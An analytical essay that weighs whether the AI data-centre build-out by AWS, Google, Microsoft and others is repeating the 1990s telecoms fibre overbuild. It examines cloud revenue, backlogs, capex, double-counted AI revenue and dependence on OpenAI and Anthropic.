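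AWS's run rate is now $184 billion, and two years of 40 per cent growth would raise it to about $360 billion. Jassy's range for reaching $1 trillion is five to ten years. Reaching it in five would require growth of 40 per cent a year, while ten would require about 18 per cent, which is less than AWS grew in 2024.

For 2027 at least, the forecast depends heavily on how quickly Amazon can build. Jassy says AWS sells capacity almost as fast as it installs it, and in July he expected demand to exceed supply throughout 2027. Millward reports that Amazon has planned its capex for the next eight to ten quarters and is discussing very large deals that run into 2029. A company with a queue of customers can predict its sales reasonably well from its construction schedule, so the 2027 forecast is more believable than the trillion-dollar one, which depends on customers who have not signed anything yet.

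AWS's revenue is already ahead of the three paths set out in a GeekWire (2026) guest article, which was written when figures were available only up to the first quarter of the year. On the optimistic path, quarterly revenue would approach the high $40 billions by the first quarter of 2027 and reach about $66 billion by the end of that year. On the pessimistic path, it would be in the low $40 billions in the first quarter of 2027 and reach $52 billion by the end of the year, which according to the article would still bring acceptable, if disappointing, returns on Amazon's capex. On the catastrophic path, demand for AI computing would fall and the AI chips would not earn back their cost. AWS took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, two quarters before the paths were expected to separate. At 40 per cent growth, it would take in $64 billion in the third quarter of 2027.

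Not all of this growth would come from AI. Jassy also told analysts that about 85 per cent of the world's IT spending is still on customers' own premises and that most of it will move to the cloud over 10 to 20 years. His figure measures spending, so it does not contradict the estimate that large cloud data centres did 89 per cent of the world's computing work in 2018. If he is right, part of AWS's growth will come from this move, so strong overall growth will not by itself prove that its investment in AI has paid off.

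### Visible revenue

Eric Sheridan, who covers American internet companies for Goldman Sachs Research, reaches a similar conclusion to Jassy's by looking at the whole market. According to GeekWire's guest article, he argues that hope and hype drove the late 1990s boom, whereas AI is in a "scale and monetization cycle" with revenue that investors can already see. In an interview published by Goldman Sachs, he said that almost every computing cycle he had followed began with a product that captured people's imagination, followed by a period of building. On this view, heavy spending is a normal stage in the spread of a technology. When there was much less AI revenue, he relied on share prices, telling Fortune (2023) that most AI-linked stocks were trading at "relatively reasonable multiples".

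Sheridan's argument from revenue is better than his argument from share prices, because revenue is money that customers have actually paid, whereas investors can misjudge a price. But it is hard to tell how much of that revenue comes from outside the industry. Wealth Professional's *Goldman Sachs says AI not yet in a bubble* reports that Sheridan himself points out the "circularity" of AI investment, in which companies that supply one another also invest in one another. Amazon, for example, owns part of the AI developer Anthropic and also sells access to Anthropic's models. Some of the industry's revenue may therefore be its own investment money coming back, and that revenue would shrink if the investment stopped.

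Sheridan's colleague Jim Covello, who covered semiconductor companies for 16 years, is more doubtful. In a discussion published by Goldman Sachs, he says that chipmakers used to thrive when their customers did, but are now thriving at their customers' expense. Unless those customers start to profit from AI, they will eventually buy fewer chips. Nvidia's sales therefore don't prove that AI is profitable for the companies buying its chips, which have to earn back what they spend.

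### Rich builders and few of them

In *AI's Great Infrastructure Boom*, Allon treats the question as a supply-chain problem and focuses more on who is building than on how fast revenue grows. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have large profits from other businesses, so they can tolerate a few years of low returns. Advanced chips and large data centres are so expensive that only a handful of companies can add much capacity, and each can see roughly what the others are doing. In the 1990s, by contrast, dozens of telecoms companies laid overlapping networks. Customers also share the hyperscalers' machines, so capacity that one customer doesn't need can go to another.

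The point about cash is weaker now. George put the free cash flow of the companies paying for the build-out at about $300 billion a year, but Amazon's and Alphabet's have since turned negative, and the hyperscalers have begun to borrow heavily. Unlike most of the failed telecoms companies, they still have profitable businesses to fall back on, so a bad outcome would be more likely to cut their profits than to bankrupt them.

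The barriers to entry are also lower than Allon suggests. Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips, have entered the market without a hyperscaler's profits behind them. Jassy thinks their business model is poor. He said in October that a cloud provider that rents capacity from neoclouds has an operating margin about 35 percentage points lower than one with long leases on its own data centres. If he is right, neoclouds are the companies most likely to fail in a downturn. Allon also expects smaller specialists to fail or be sold cheaply.

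Sharing machines protects a provider when one customer has overestimated its needs, but does little if they all have. A general disappointment with AI would leave the hyperscalers with chips they could not rent to anyone.

Allon does not expect a smooth build-out. He writes mainly about the bullwhip effect, in which a modest change in final demand causes much larger swings in orders further up the supply chain. When chips are scarce and take more than six months to arrive, buyers order more than they need to be sure of getting some. Suppliers mistake those orders for real demand and expand, and the new supply arrives after buyers have stopped over-ordering. He cites a simulation by Jan Fransoo and colleagues in which orders and deliveries of AI chips swing out of step for three or four years, followed by steady growth after 2030. Fransoo and colleagues thought overcapacity was likely to appear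 by 2025, but Amazon and Microsoft were still reporting shortages in late 2026.

The delay is evidence against their timing more than against the mechanism, because over-ordering happens during shortages. Jassy says that two large customers asked to buy all of AWS's Graviton processors for 2026, and he presents this as a sign of strong demand. It may be, but customers who were afraid of running out would also make such requests.

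## The view that AI spending is repeating the telecoms overbuild

In the mid-1990s American telecoms companies had good reasons to build. Web use was spreading quickly, and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 had opened the industry to new competitors. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They argue that neither can be understood without these changes in technology and regulation, which left forecasters highly uncertain and, in the end, badly wrong.

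### How much the companies built

An optical fibre is a strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. Companies bury cables of many strands, usually in ducts beside railways, roads and pipelines. Route miles measure the length of the path, while fibre miles multiply that length by the number of strands, so one mile of a 100-strand cable is one route mile but 100 fibre miles.

Christiaan Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, counted route miles from companies' filings, press releases and network maps. The national networks grew from 104,444 route miles in 1996 to 396,125 in 2001, but these totals count some miles several times, because a company could swap or buy long-term rights to use a competitor's ducts or fibre and then advertise the route as part of its own network. The miles that companies owned only doubled, from 100,943 to 210,516.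 Shared miles made up 62 per cent of the apparent growth.

Estimates of spending also vary with what they cover. RHK, a telecoms research firm, estimated that American telephone companies spent about $377 billion on their networks, including mobile ones, from 1997 to 2001. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) quotes an estimate by Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied internet traffic at AT&T, that $150 billion of American spending went on unnecessary networks, with another $50 billion wasted elsewhere. The Deseret News's much lower figure of $35 billion covers only two years and only networks built for the internet.

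### The claim that traffic doubled every hundred days

Much of this building relied on the false claim that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. Laser Focus World, a trade magazine, reports that an industry association traced the claim to a February 1997 press release from WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest internet backbones. The US Department of Commerce repeated it in April 1998. In *off-topic*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) points out that the department got UUNET's estimate second-hand, from a software company's white paper. In late 2000 the head of Level 3, which was building a national network, was still telling financial analysts that traffic was doubling at this rate and that fibre could not keep up.

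Traffic had grown that fast only briefly, in 1995 and 1996. In other years it roughly doubled, according to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*. If the faster rate had continued from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, 500 million internet users would each have had to use about 1.5 megabits per second around the clock. Most had modems that could carry at most 0.028 megabits per second.

Builders also applied the internet's supposed growth rate to whole networks, although the internet was still a small part of them. The table takes the shares and growth rates from Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* and projects them forward four years.

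| Use of long-distance networks | Bandwidth, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Bandwidth, end of 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Private data lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

The result matches Odlyzko's estimate that demand grew about fourfold. Potential capacity grew about 500-fold over the same period, because companies had five times as many miles of fibre and new equipment that sent many colours of light down one strand let each mile carry 100 times as much. If internet traffic had doubled every hundred days, as WorldCom claimed, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, so a builder who believed the claim could have concluded that even 500 times the capacity was too little.

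### How much of the fibre lay unused

The Deseret News reported in 2001 that only 5 per cent of the fibre in the ground was active. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) shows how easily people confused such figures, because some counted strands and others counted traffic. Channel Futures (2001) reported that one study of strands led its author to deny that there was a glut.

| Measure | Share in use |
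|---|---|
| Strands in American carriers' networks, 2001 (Merrill Lynch, in Hardy) | 35% |
| Strands on 22 routes between American cities, 2001 (TeleChoice, in Channel Futures) | 22% |
| Average traffic as a share of working capacity, 2002 (Merrill Lynch, in Hardy) | 10.7% |
| Potential capacity into Chicago, about 2003 (TeleGeography, in Laser Focus World) | 1.3% |

Some of this slack was normal. Engineers build networks for peak traffic, and average use had historically been about 15 per cent of capacity. Digging a trench costs far more than adding strands to a cable, so carriers sensibly buried more fibre than they needed. Even so, potential capacity had grown 125 times as much as demand. If demand doubled every year, it would have taken seven years to catch up.

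An AI surplus would probably look different from the telecoms one. Bank of Italy economists estimate that the rack of chips accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre, so nobody has a reason to install spare chips the way carriers buried spare fibre. The first sign of a surplus is more likely to be falling rental prices than chips that have never been switched on.

The telecoms industry was slow to accept that it had overbuilt. In spring 2002 the president of its American trade association predicted that, by the end of that year or in 2003, there would be a shortage so severe that some callers would "not get dial tone".

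### The bust and the later use of the cables

Rising traffic did not bring in enough money. According to Hogendorn's figures, the American telecoms industry's revenue rose by only 19 per cent after inflation between 1997 and 2001, while demand for long-distance bandwidth quadrupled. Companies with parallel routes had cut their prices to win customers. Revenue per route mile was 5 per cent above its 1990 level in 1996, but 65 per cent below it by 2001.

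WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002, which followed an accounting scandal, was the largest the United States had seen. Fierce Network's *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech ‘glut’?* also lists Global Crossing, Winstar and Metromedia Fiber Network among the failures. In October 2002, Michael Powell, the industry's chief regulator, cited nearly 500,000 lost jobs, $2 trillion in lost market value and, by some estimates, nearly $1 trillion of debt (*Remarks of Michael K. Powell*, 2002). Noam (2006) puts the worldwide industry's fall in share values at $4 trillion and its debts at more than $1 trillion.

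AT&T, Sprint, Qwest and Level 3 all avoided bankruptcy, and by Hogendorn's figures they owned 46 per cent of the physical route miles. His statement that almost all of the national networks were in bankruptcy in 2002 is therefore an exaggeration.

He also disputes that companies dug too many routes, and blames the price collapse on their willingness to share routes. This usefully corrects the popular story, but it doesn't rule out a glut. Revenue per owned mile still fell by a third from its 1990 level, even though each mile could carry far more data than before.

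It is unclear what became of the fibre. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, writes in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* that bankrupt companies' fibre became the basis of today's internet, and that internet services could be free because the fibre was almost free. In a 2023 exchange between network engineers, Odlyzko said his impression was that carriers never used much of the fibre from around 2000, and he asked for solid data from even one large carrier. Better fibre had come on the market, and at least some carriers ran it through ducts they had left empty. One of the engineers, Dan Magorian, replied in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* that most of the old fibre was a standard type that should still work. If Odlyzko is right, the trenches and ducts proved more valuable than the fibre itself.

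### The case that AI will follow

Mark MacCarthy (2026), in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, accepts that data centres are in short supply and cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that demand will outrun new capacity through 2028. But he considers the shortage temporary. He argues that investors each seeking the highest return can together build far more than customers will pay for, as they did with railways and internet networks. He expects the AI overbuild to be large enough for its collapse to cause a recession, and thinks American policymakers have no tools to prevent it.

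The history of fibre supports his point that a shortage can end quickly. Revenue per route mile peaked in 1996 and had fallen by more than half by 1999.

However, AI companies do not depend on an invented growth rate. According to MacCarthy, Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. That is a 330-fold increase, or a doubling every 87 days, which is faster than the growth WorldCom claimed.

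The danger is in assuming that such growth will last, as telecoms builders mistakenly did when internet traffic grew this fast in 1995 and 1996. Traffic from other companies' software to Google's models grew by 40 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, a rate that doubles it about every six months. This is only part of Google's total traffic, so it doesn't prove that the total is slowing, but a builder planning for a doubling every 87 days would need to be sure that the total wasn't slowing. Revenue may also grow much more slowly than use, as it did in telecoms.

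Forecasts of power demand can also count the same project more than once, much as telecoms companies counted shared routes. MacCarthy describes "phantom" data centres, whose developers ask several utilities for the same power. Utilities have begun to remove these from their waiting lists.

One reply to MacCarthy is Jassy's point that AWS sells capacity almost as fast as it installs it, whereas most of the telecoms fibre lay unused. This is an important difference, but it shows only that past orders were justified. MacCarthy cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that data-centre capacity will double in 2027, and full data centres in 2026 cannot show that customers will pay for twice as much capacity.

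Another reply, from Allon, is that today's builders are richer than the telecoms companies, many of which had borrowed heavily, including from their own equipment suppliers. But a rich company can still build too much, and can keep doing so for longer.

### Too little demand, or demand that comes too late

The critics disagree about what will go wrong. Some expect too little demand for AI at prices that cover its cost. Ed Zitron, a technology writer, emphasises how few customers account for the industry's sales. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that language models are reliable, compares hyperscalers to airlines, which have small margins, intense competition and high expenses, according to Fortune (2026). Because airlines have plenty of passengers, his comparison could hold even if demand for AI kept growing, provided that competition pushed prices close to costs.

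Dave Vellante, a technology analyst, thinks AI can change the economy and still ruin its investors. In SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026), he argues that the bubble will burst if usable capacity and financial commitments grow faster than AI revenue. His clearest example is Stargate, OpenAI and Oracle's data-centre programme, where he thinks commitments are ahead of construction, use and cash flow. In autumn 2025, Thompson counted $1.4 trillion of OpenAI deals, compared with reported revenue of $13 billion.

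The telecoms bust fits Vellante's argument better than the argument that customers will lose interest. American internet traffic grew by 85 per cent in 2002, in the middle of the bust, but much of the demand came too late for the companies that had borrowed to serve it.

Late demand would cost the companies building AI data centres more than it cost the telecoms companies, because chips wear out sooner than fibre. Engineers expected fibre to last at least 25 years, so a five-year wait for demand used up at most a fifth of its life. The same wait would use up most or all of the five or six years that Amazon expects its chips to last.

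An AI surplus might not last as long as the telecoms one did. If the world had twice the AI capacity it needed and demand grew by 50 per cent a year, customers would use up the surplus in about 20 months, provided that builders added no more capacity. A company with other profits could wait that long, but one with large loans and no other business might fail first.

### Whether shortages prevent an overbuild

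Shortages of chips and power may keep builders from overbuilding. In autumn 2025 Microsoft's Amy Hood said the company had been short of space and power, not chips, for several years. Vellante also lists memory, chip packaging and networking as bottlenecks.

He answers that bottlenecks only postpone the discovery of a surplus, because they delay when buyers have enough choice to bargain over prices. Suppose that customers want 50 units of capacity this year, 65 next year and 80 the year after, and that builders supply 40, 60 and then 90. Everything sells in the first two years, so the sales figures show no sign of a surplus. In the third year, 10 units are left over, and the builders have already paid for them because they had to place the orders during the shortage.

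Shortages also make a later surplus more expensive, because a company that buys memory at 2026 prices may have to compete with one that buys it for much less after the shortage ends.

But Vellante's answer applies only to capacity that is delayed, and some capacity may never be built. MacCarthy reports that Texas and New York have halted the construction of new AI data centres, and that developers have cancelled $260 billion of projects in 2026. Slow building also gives demand time to grow. Bottlenecks can therefore shrink an eventual surplus as well as delay it. Today's shortages are consistent with either outcome, so they are weak evidence for either side. The price of renting AI chips once supply eases would be much better evidence.

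### Whether society gains from an overbuild

Thompson also expects the AI bubble to burst, but thinks the outcome could still be good. He draws on the economist Carlota Perez, who argued that speculators lose money funding railways, power networks and other infrastructure that the rest of the economy then uses. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, made a similar argument at a conference in Turin in October 2025. He called the AI boom an "industrial bubble" and compared it with the biotechnology boom of the 1990s, which lost investors money but produced life-saving drugs.

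The economist Randall Morck suggests why this might be true in general. Economies tend to invest too little in innovation, and manias for new technologies may make up some of the shortfall, even though the investors lose money. But his argument does not show that any particular boom did more good than harm. Without the bubble, companies would probably have laid much of the fibre later, when they needed it, so the main benefit was that the internet had cheap capacity some years sooner. The lost jobs and savings count against that benefit.

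Thompson recognises that the argument is weaker for AI because chips don't last long enough to become cheap equipment for later users. He hopes the lasting benefit will come from chip factories and, above all, power stations, which could supply cheap electricity for decades. Hood expected Microsoft's data-centre sites to last 15 to 20 years. But if chips and their racks take two-thirds of the money, only about a third of data-centre spending buys anything that lasts. The comparison with fibre is closest if Odlyzko is right that the ducts mattered most, because a building with a power connection, like a duct, can take newer equipment.

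### Railways, electrification and shares of GDP

InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* compares the telecoms bust with the American railway boom after the Civil War, which led to two cycles of boom and bust and to depressions in 1873 and 1893. After Britain's railway crash of the late 1840s, traffic and revenue grew tenfold between 1850 and 1900, while the network only tripled in length. Demand eventually justified the railways, but chips, unlike tracks, don't stay useful for decades while demand grows.

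Hogendorn also describes how a bankrupt American railway, having no other use for its route, shed some of its debt and kept running trains. Bankruptcy therefore reduced neither the number of competitors nor the pressure on prices. Many bankrupt telecoms companies had only bought rights to use other companies' routes, and could leave the industry for good. An AI data centre is more like a railway in this respect. If its owner failed, a new owner could buy it cheaply and charge less than a hyperscaler that had paid the full price, and the hyperscaler's wealth would not protect its profits.

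Commentators often compare the size of these booms by their share of GDP, but published figures for American railways range from 2.2 to 6 per cent. The figure depends on whether one uses the peak year or an average, whether one includes locomotives and land, and whose estimate of nineteenth-century GDP one chooses, since official American figures begin only in 1929. These shares can be compared with each other or with AI's only if they are calculated the same way.

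The same problem affects AI, even with good data. The four hyperscalers' capex guidance for 2026 is about 2.3 per cent of America's GDP of roughly $32 trillion. Counting only the increase since 2022 reduces the share to 1.8 per cent. Using TrendForce's figure for nine companies gives 3 per cent, although four of them are Chinese. The hyperscalers' capex is only about 0.6 per cent of world GDP. All four calculations include some spending unrelated to AI.

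RHK's total for telecoms averages about $75 billion a year over five years, or 0.8 per cent of American GDP at the time. The peak year was higher, but even if it was 50 per cent above the average, at 1.2 per cent of GDP, the AI boom is larger relative to the economy. We can't tell from the published shares whether it is also larger than the railway boom.

Spending on electrification had no comparable peak, because power companies, factories and households spread it over several decades. Electrification is more useful as evidence of how long businesses take to adapt to a new technology. The economic historian Paul David found that factories gained the full benefit of electric motors only after they reorganised work around the machines. If businesses take as long to adapt to AI, demand could come too late for many of today's chips, even if the technology succeeds.

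### Judging each part of the industry separately

In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) try to replace these broad comparisons with a method. They define a bubble as the part of an asset's price that its expected cash flows cannot justify. They propose testing each layer of the industry separately, from chips and data centres to AI developers and applications. Each test would combine price movements, estimates of value, measures of hype and an assessment of whether the investment can pay for itself.

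The paper reviews other people's evidence and contains no tests or new measurements of its own. It concludes that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". In its view, the leading chipmakers and cloud companies have substantial support from real revenue, and there is more risk in speculative data-centre projects, the valuations of private AI developers and applications that make little profit. This is a reasonable judgement, but it is not an independent finding that could settle the argument between MacCarthy and Jassy.

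Statistical tests that detect explosive growth in a share price could not settle the question either because, as Wang and Chen acknowledge, the company's real earnings may be growing explosively too. Their comparison with fibre is more helpful. They point out that telecoms companies built networks that eventually proved useful but often got the timing and the financing wrong. A data centre becomes financially risky when its loans outlast the useful life of its equipment.

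For cloud companies, they propose a simple yearly condition for whether AI investment pays:

AI revenue ≥ capex ÷ L + operating costs + r × K

Here L is the useful life of the equipment in years, K is the total capital invested and r is the yearly return investors require. The condition is too lenient for a company that has been building for several years, because it includes depreciation only on the latest year's purchases. If a company spends $100 a year on equipment that lasts five years, its annual depreciation reaches $100 by the fifth year, but the formula includes only $20.

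## Whether customers' spending supports the build-out

Outsiders can't simply look up the AI revenue in Wang and Chen's condition. Cloud companies report total revenue, which includes ordinary storage and databases. AI developers' revenue overlaps with that total because the developers spend so much of it on cloud computing. The published figures clearly show that spending is rising fast, but it is less clear how much of the money comes from people and businesses that use AI and how much comes from investors.

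### Cloud revenue and backlog

AWS's revenue was $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 39 per cent more than a year earlier, and its operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion, according to Amazon. Google Cloud's revenue doubled, and Xinhua reports that its operating profit tripled, from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion. Operating profit was 39 per cent of AWS's revenue, up from about 35 per cent a year earlier, and 36 per cent of Google Cloud's, up from 24 per cent.

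Neither company, then, seems to be selling at a loss to grow. But operating profit doesn't yet include the cost of data centres still under construction. In the same quarter, Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more cash than it brought in (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said that growth was "very, very strong" even without TPU system sales, but gave no figure (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*).

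Microsoft's Azure took in $100 billion in the financial year to June 2026 and was growing by 41 per cent, according to Zitron's *The AI Demand Bubble*. Microsoft put its AI run rate at $37 billion in the quarter to March but gave no new figure for the quarter to June.

Backlog is contracted revenue for services the provider has not yet delivered. AWS's backlog is $578 billion, according to *Amazon's (NASDAQ: AMZN) $578 Billion Backlog Anchors Bull Case* (Prior, 2026). That is about three years of revenue at the current rate, and up from $496 billion three months earlier. Google Cloud's backlog was $155 billion in September 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*, and figures that Zitron quotes imply about $520 billion by mid-2026. The same figures imply about $680 billion for Microsoft, though this covers the whole company,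 including its office software.

These contracts are better evidence of demand than a company's own forecast, because customers have signed them. Jassy has also said customers have booked AWS's capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon earnings preview*). But a backlog becomes revenue only if the provider finishes the data centres and the customers can still pay.

### Where AWS stands on the GeekWire paths

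The pessimistic path in GeekWire's guest article assumes that AWS's quarterly revenue keeps growing by about $2 billion each quarter, reaching $52 billion by the end of 2027. It was growing at that pace when the article appeared, from $35.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 (Amazon, 2026) to $37.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Amazon's next release.

AWS's quarterly revenue then rose by about $4.7 billion in the second quarter, based on the $169 billion run rate that Amazon published in July, and by about $3.7 billion in the third. On the pessimistic path, third-quarter revenue would have been $41.6 billion, $4.4 billion below the actual figure.

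To reach the optimistic path's $66 billion by the end of 2027, AWS has to add $4 billion in each of the next five quarters, slightly less than its average for the last two. If it went back to adding $2 billion a quarter, it would end 2027 at $56 billion, still above the pessimistic path. AWS is therefore on course for the optimistic result, but the paths track total revenue, so they don't show who is paying.

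### Counting each dollar once

Suppose a programmer pays $20 for a coding assistant. The assistant's maker pays Anthropic $17 for the use of its model, and Anthropic pays AWS $13 for computing. Together the three companies report $50 of revenue, although the programmer paid only $20. If AWS spends its $13 on Nvidia chips, that money is counted as revenue a fourth time.

The overlaps between suppliers' AI revenues are large. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) compares the AI revenue of 68 suppliers. Dubach estimates that about $11 billion of Microsoft's $37 billion AI run rate also appeared in OpenAI's revenue, and that about $7 billion of AWS's $15 billion also appeared in Anthropic's. Disclosed run rates in early 2026 total $386 billion. Excluding the chipmakers, whose main customers are the other companies on the list, reduces the total to about $131 billion, and adjusting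 for the remaining overlaps reduces it to about $123 billion.

Definitions affect the estimates even more than double counting does. Dubach found published estimates of AI spending in 2025 ranging from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion. The lower estimate, from the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, covers only American businesses' spending on generative AI and is based on a survey of 495 managers. The higher one, from the research firm Gartner, includes $298 billion for smartphones with AI features but only $14 billion for AI models. Few people who buy these phones are paying for data centres, so Gartner's figure is of little use for judging whether customers' spending supports the build-out.

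Exponential View, a research group led by the writer Azeem Azhar, avoids double counting by starting with what final customers pay and crediting each company only with what it keeps. It estimates that customers paid $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Of that, application companies kept $2.5 billion after paying their suppliers, model developers kept $5 billion, and the remaining $22.5 billion went to data-centre operators (reported by the economist Brad DeLong in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*).

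In its June 2026 report, Exponential View put customers' spending at $110 billion over twelve months, with a run rate of $175 billion. A summary by Kostov, in *The State of the AI Economy*, assigns the first figure to the calendar year 2025 and the second to 2026. This is probably a mistake. The research organisation Epoch AI describes the $175 billion as a run rate for June (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*), and that reading fits the other numbers. Kostov reports that revenue has grown by around 35 per cent a quarter for over a year. Working forwards and backwards from the $30 billion at that rate gives:

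| Quarter | Customers' spending |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $16.5bn |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $22.2bn |
| First quarter of 2026 | $30.0bn |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $40.5bn |
| Twelve months to June 2026 | $109bn |

The same method gives only about $60 billion for the whole of 2025.

Dubach's $123 billion is close to Exponential View's first-quarter figure, which comes to $120 billion a year. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates probably rely on many of the same company statements. Dubach considers only about $63–73 billion of his total well documented, because the rest comes from press reports, executives' remarks and outside estimates.

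### Customers' spending compared with capex

A run rate of $175 billion is just under a quarter of the four hyperscalers' planned capex for 2026. If data-centre operators still receive three-quarters of what customers pay, their share is about $130 billion a year, or 18 per cent of that capex. In the first quarter of 2026, according to DeLong, chip designers took in more than three times what the final customers paid for AI, with $81.6 billion going to Nvidia and about $15 billion to the others.

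Revenue lags behind construction, so the current ratio of customers' spending to capex does not by itself mean that the hyperscalers are building too much. But they are clearly building for a much larger market than today's, so the growth rate of spending matters more than the current ratio. If customers' spending kept growing by 35 per cent a quarter, it would pass the 2026 capex figure in the autumn of 2027. At 15 per cent a quarter, which is still a very fast 75 per cent a year, it would take until the end of 2028.

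The two largest AI developers have grown faster than AWS did at the same size. You and Bye put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, about the same as AWS's in early 2015. AWS's customers were then increasing their spending quickly, but AWS still took almost eleven years to reach $142 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic reached $30 billion within a year and $105 billion by August 2026. OpenAI accounted for over $40 billion of that, and Anthropic for a reported $65 billion.

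The size of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is uncertain because the two companies count sales through cloud platforms differently. Anthropic records everything the customer pays, while OpenAI records only the share it receives from the cloud company. Their combined revenue also isn't directly comparable with AWS's, since both developers pay much of it to the owners of data centres.

Exponential View likewise found that generative AI's revenue has grown three times as fast as that of any earlier technology, including the internet, according to Kostov's summary. In 2023 the industry needed 180 days to add $1 billion, and it now needs two. The two-day figure must refer to the run rate, which on the estimates above rose by about $42 billion between the first and second quarters. Existing clouds and networks helped AI reach customers, but these figures are still good evidence of demand.

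You and Bye are more cautious about whether the pace will last. They suggest the 2026 acceleration may reflect a single advance, the arrival of AI agents good enough to write software with little help. Revenue jumped similarly after ChatGPT's release, growing more than tenfold in 2023, but growth slowed to threefold in 2024. The two developers' combined run rate nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, though the dates and figures are too uncertain to prove that growth is slowing.

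### How much growth depends on two companies

Zitron's main objection is that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the cloud providers' AI revenue and most of their growth. The providers don't publish these figures, so he relies on bank analysts. Barclays estimates that the two will provide 73 per cent of AWS's AI revenue in 2026, or $23.1 billion out of $31.6 billion. UBS puts the share at 59 per cent. For Microsoft, Wells Fargo estimates 70 per cent or more.

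His claim about growth is right for some clouds but not all. The table compares the estimated rise in the two developers' payments with the rise in each cloud's total revenue. It assumes 40 per cent growth for AWS in the last quarter of 2026 and for Azure in the year to June 2027. The Google figures use the analysts' consensus that Zitron quotes.

| Cloud and period | Rise in payments from OpenAI and Anthropic | Rise in cloud revenue | Share of growth |
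|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, 2026 | $18bn | $47bn | 38% |
| Azure, year to June 2027 | $26bn | $40bn | 65% |
| Google Cloud, 2027 | $55bn | $68bn | 81% |

By these estimates, most of AWS's growth comes from customers other than the two developers. The margin for error is small, however. If the two developers spent $29 billion with AWS in 2026 instead of $23 billion, they would account for half of its growth. For Azure and Google Cloud, the estimates support Zitron's argument, although they are mostly forecasts.

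Microsoft's Amy Hood has said that 90 per cent of the company's cloud revenue comes from outside the two developers. Zitron dismisses this because Microsoft's definition of cloud revenue includes office software and part of LinkedIn. He is right that little can be inferred about Azure from Hood's figure. Her figure is also compatible with his own, since Wells Fargo estimates that the two developers account for 23 per cent of Azure's revenue, or $23 billion, which would be a tenth of a $230 billion cloud business.

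Zitron goes too far when he concludes that there is "not really that much demand for AI" outside OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies rent computing partly to serve their own customers, who may be numerous even if the cloud providers deal directly with only two large customers. Zitron also treats Amazon's sales of Anthropic's models to other businesses as dependence on Anthropic. That is reasonable for estimating what Amazon would lose if Anthropic failed, but the money still comes from those businesses, and Bedrock, the Amazon service that sells them the models, also offers models from many other developers.

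It matters more whether the two can pay their bills out of sales. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to roughly $30 billion in March and $65 billion in July. Even if it had stopped growing in July, its 2026 revenue would be about $45 billion, compared with estimated payments of $14 billion to Amazon and $22 billion to Google. The comparison is rough because the estimates come from different analysts and leave out Anthropic's other costs, but it suggests that customers' spending covers a large part of what Anthropic pays cloud providers.

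OpenAI depends more on its investors. It expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Zitron. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the start of the year, so even if that rate reached $60 billion by December, revenue for the year would be under $40 billion. Cloud companies are among the investors making up the difference, so part of their own growth is not yet evidence of demand from people who use AI.

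Anthropic and OpenAI have made spending commitments much larger than their current sales. Anthropic's prospectus lists commitments of at least $518 billion, about eight times its July revenue run rate. According to Zitron, OpenAI projects that it will spend $750 billion on computing over three and a half years, or more than $210 billion a year. Both companies can meet these commitments only if their revenue keeps multiplying or investors keep funding them. If growth slowed, they could fall short even at rates that would be exceptional in other industries.

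### How this differs from AWS's early customers

AWS's early customers included a video start-up, a newspaper and a large retailer. They usually rented by the hour and could leave at any time, so AWS had much less contracted revenue than it has now. But it also depended less on any one customer. Keeping all 3,500 servers used by Animoto, the video start-up, running for a year would have cost about $3 million at 10 cents an hour each, or 5 per cent of AWS's run rate in 2009. Animoto soon gave most of them up.

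Barclays estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will account for about 13 per cent of AWS's total revenue in 2026. That is high for two customers, but most of AWS's business would survive without them. They make up a much larger share of its backlog. Zitron reports that they accounted for at least $238 billion, or 48 per cent, of the $496 billion that AWS had under contract in mid-2026. Across Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, they account for at least $1 trillion of a combined backlog of about $2.3 trillion.

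AWS's current revenue supports the comparison with the early cloud better than its backlog does. The early cloud grew as thousands of customers each rented a little more, whereas the AI build-out relies on very large spending promises from two young companies. A mistake by either one could leave entire data centres without a tenant. The hyperscalers could rent that capacity to others, but probably at a lower price, because so much would come on the market at once.

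### Why chipmakers take most of the revenue

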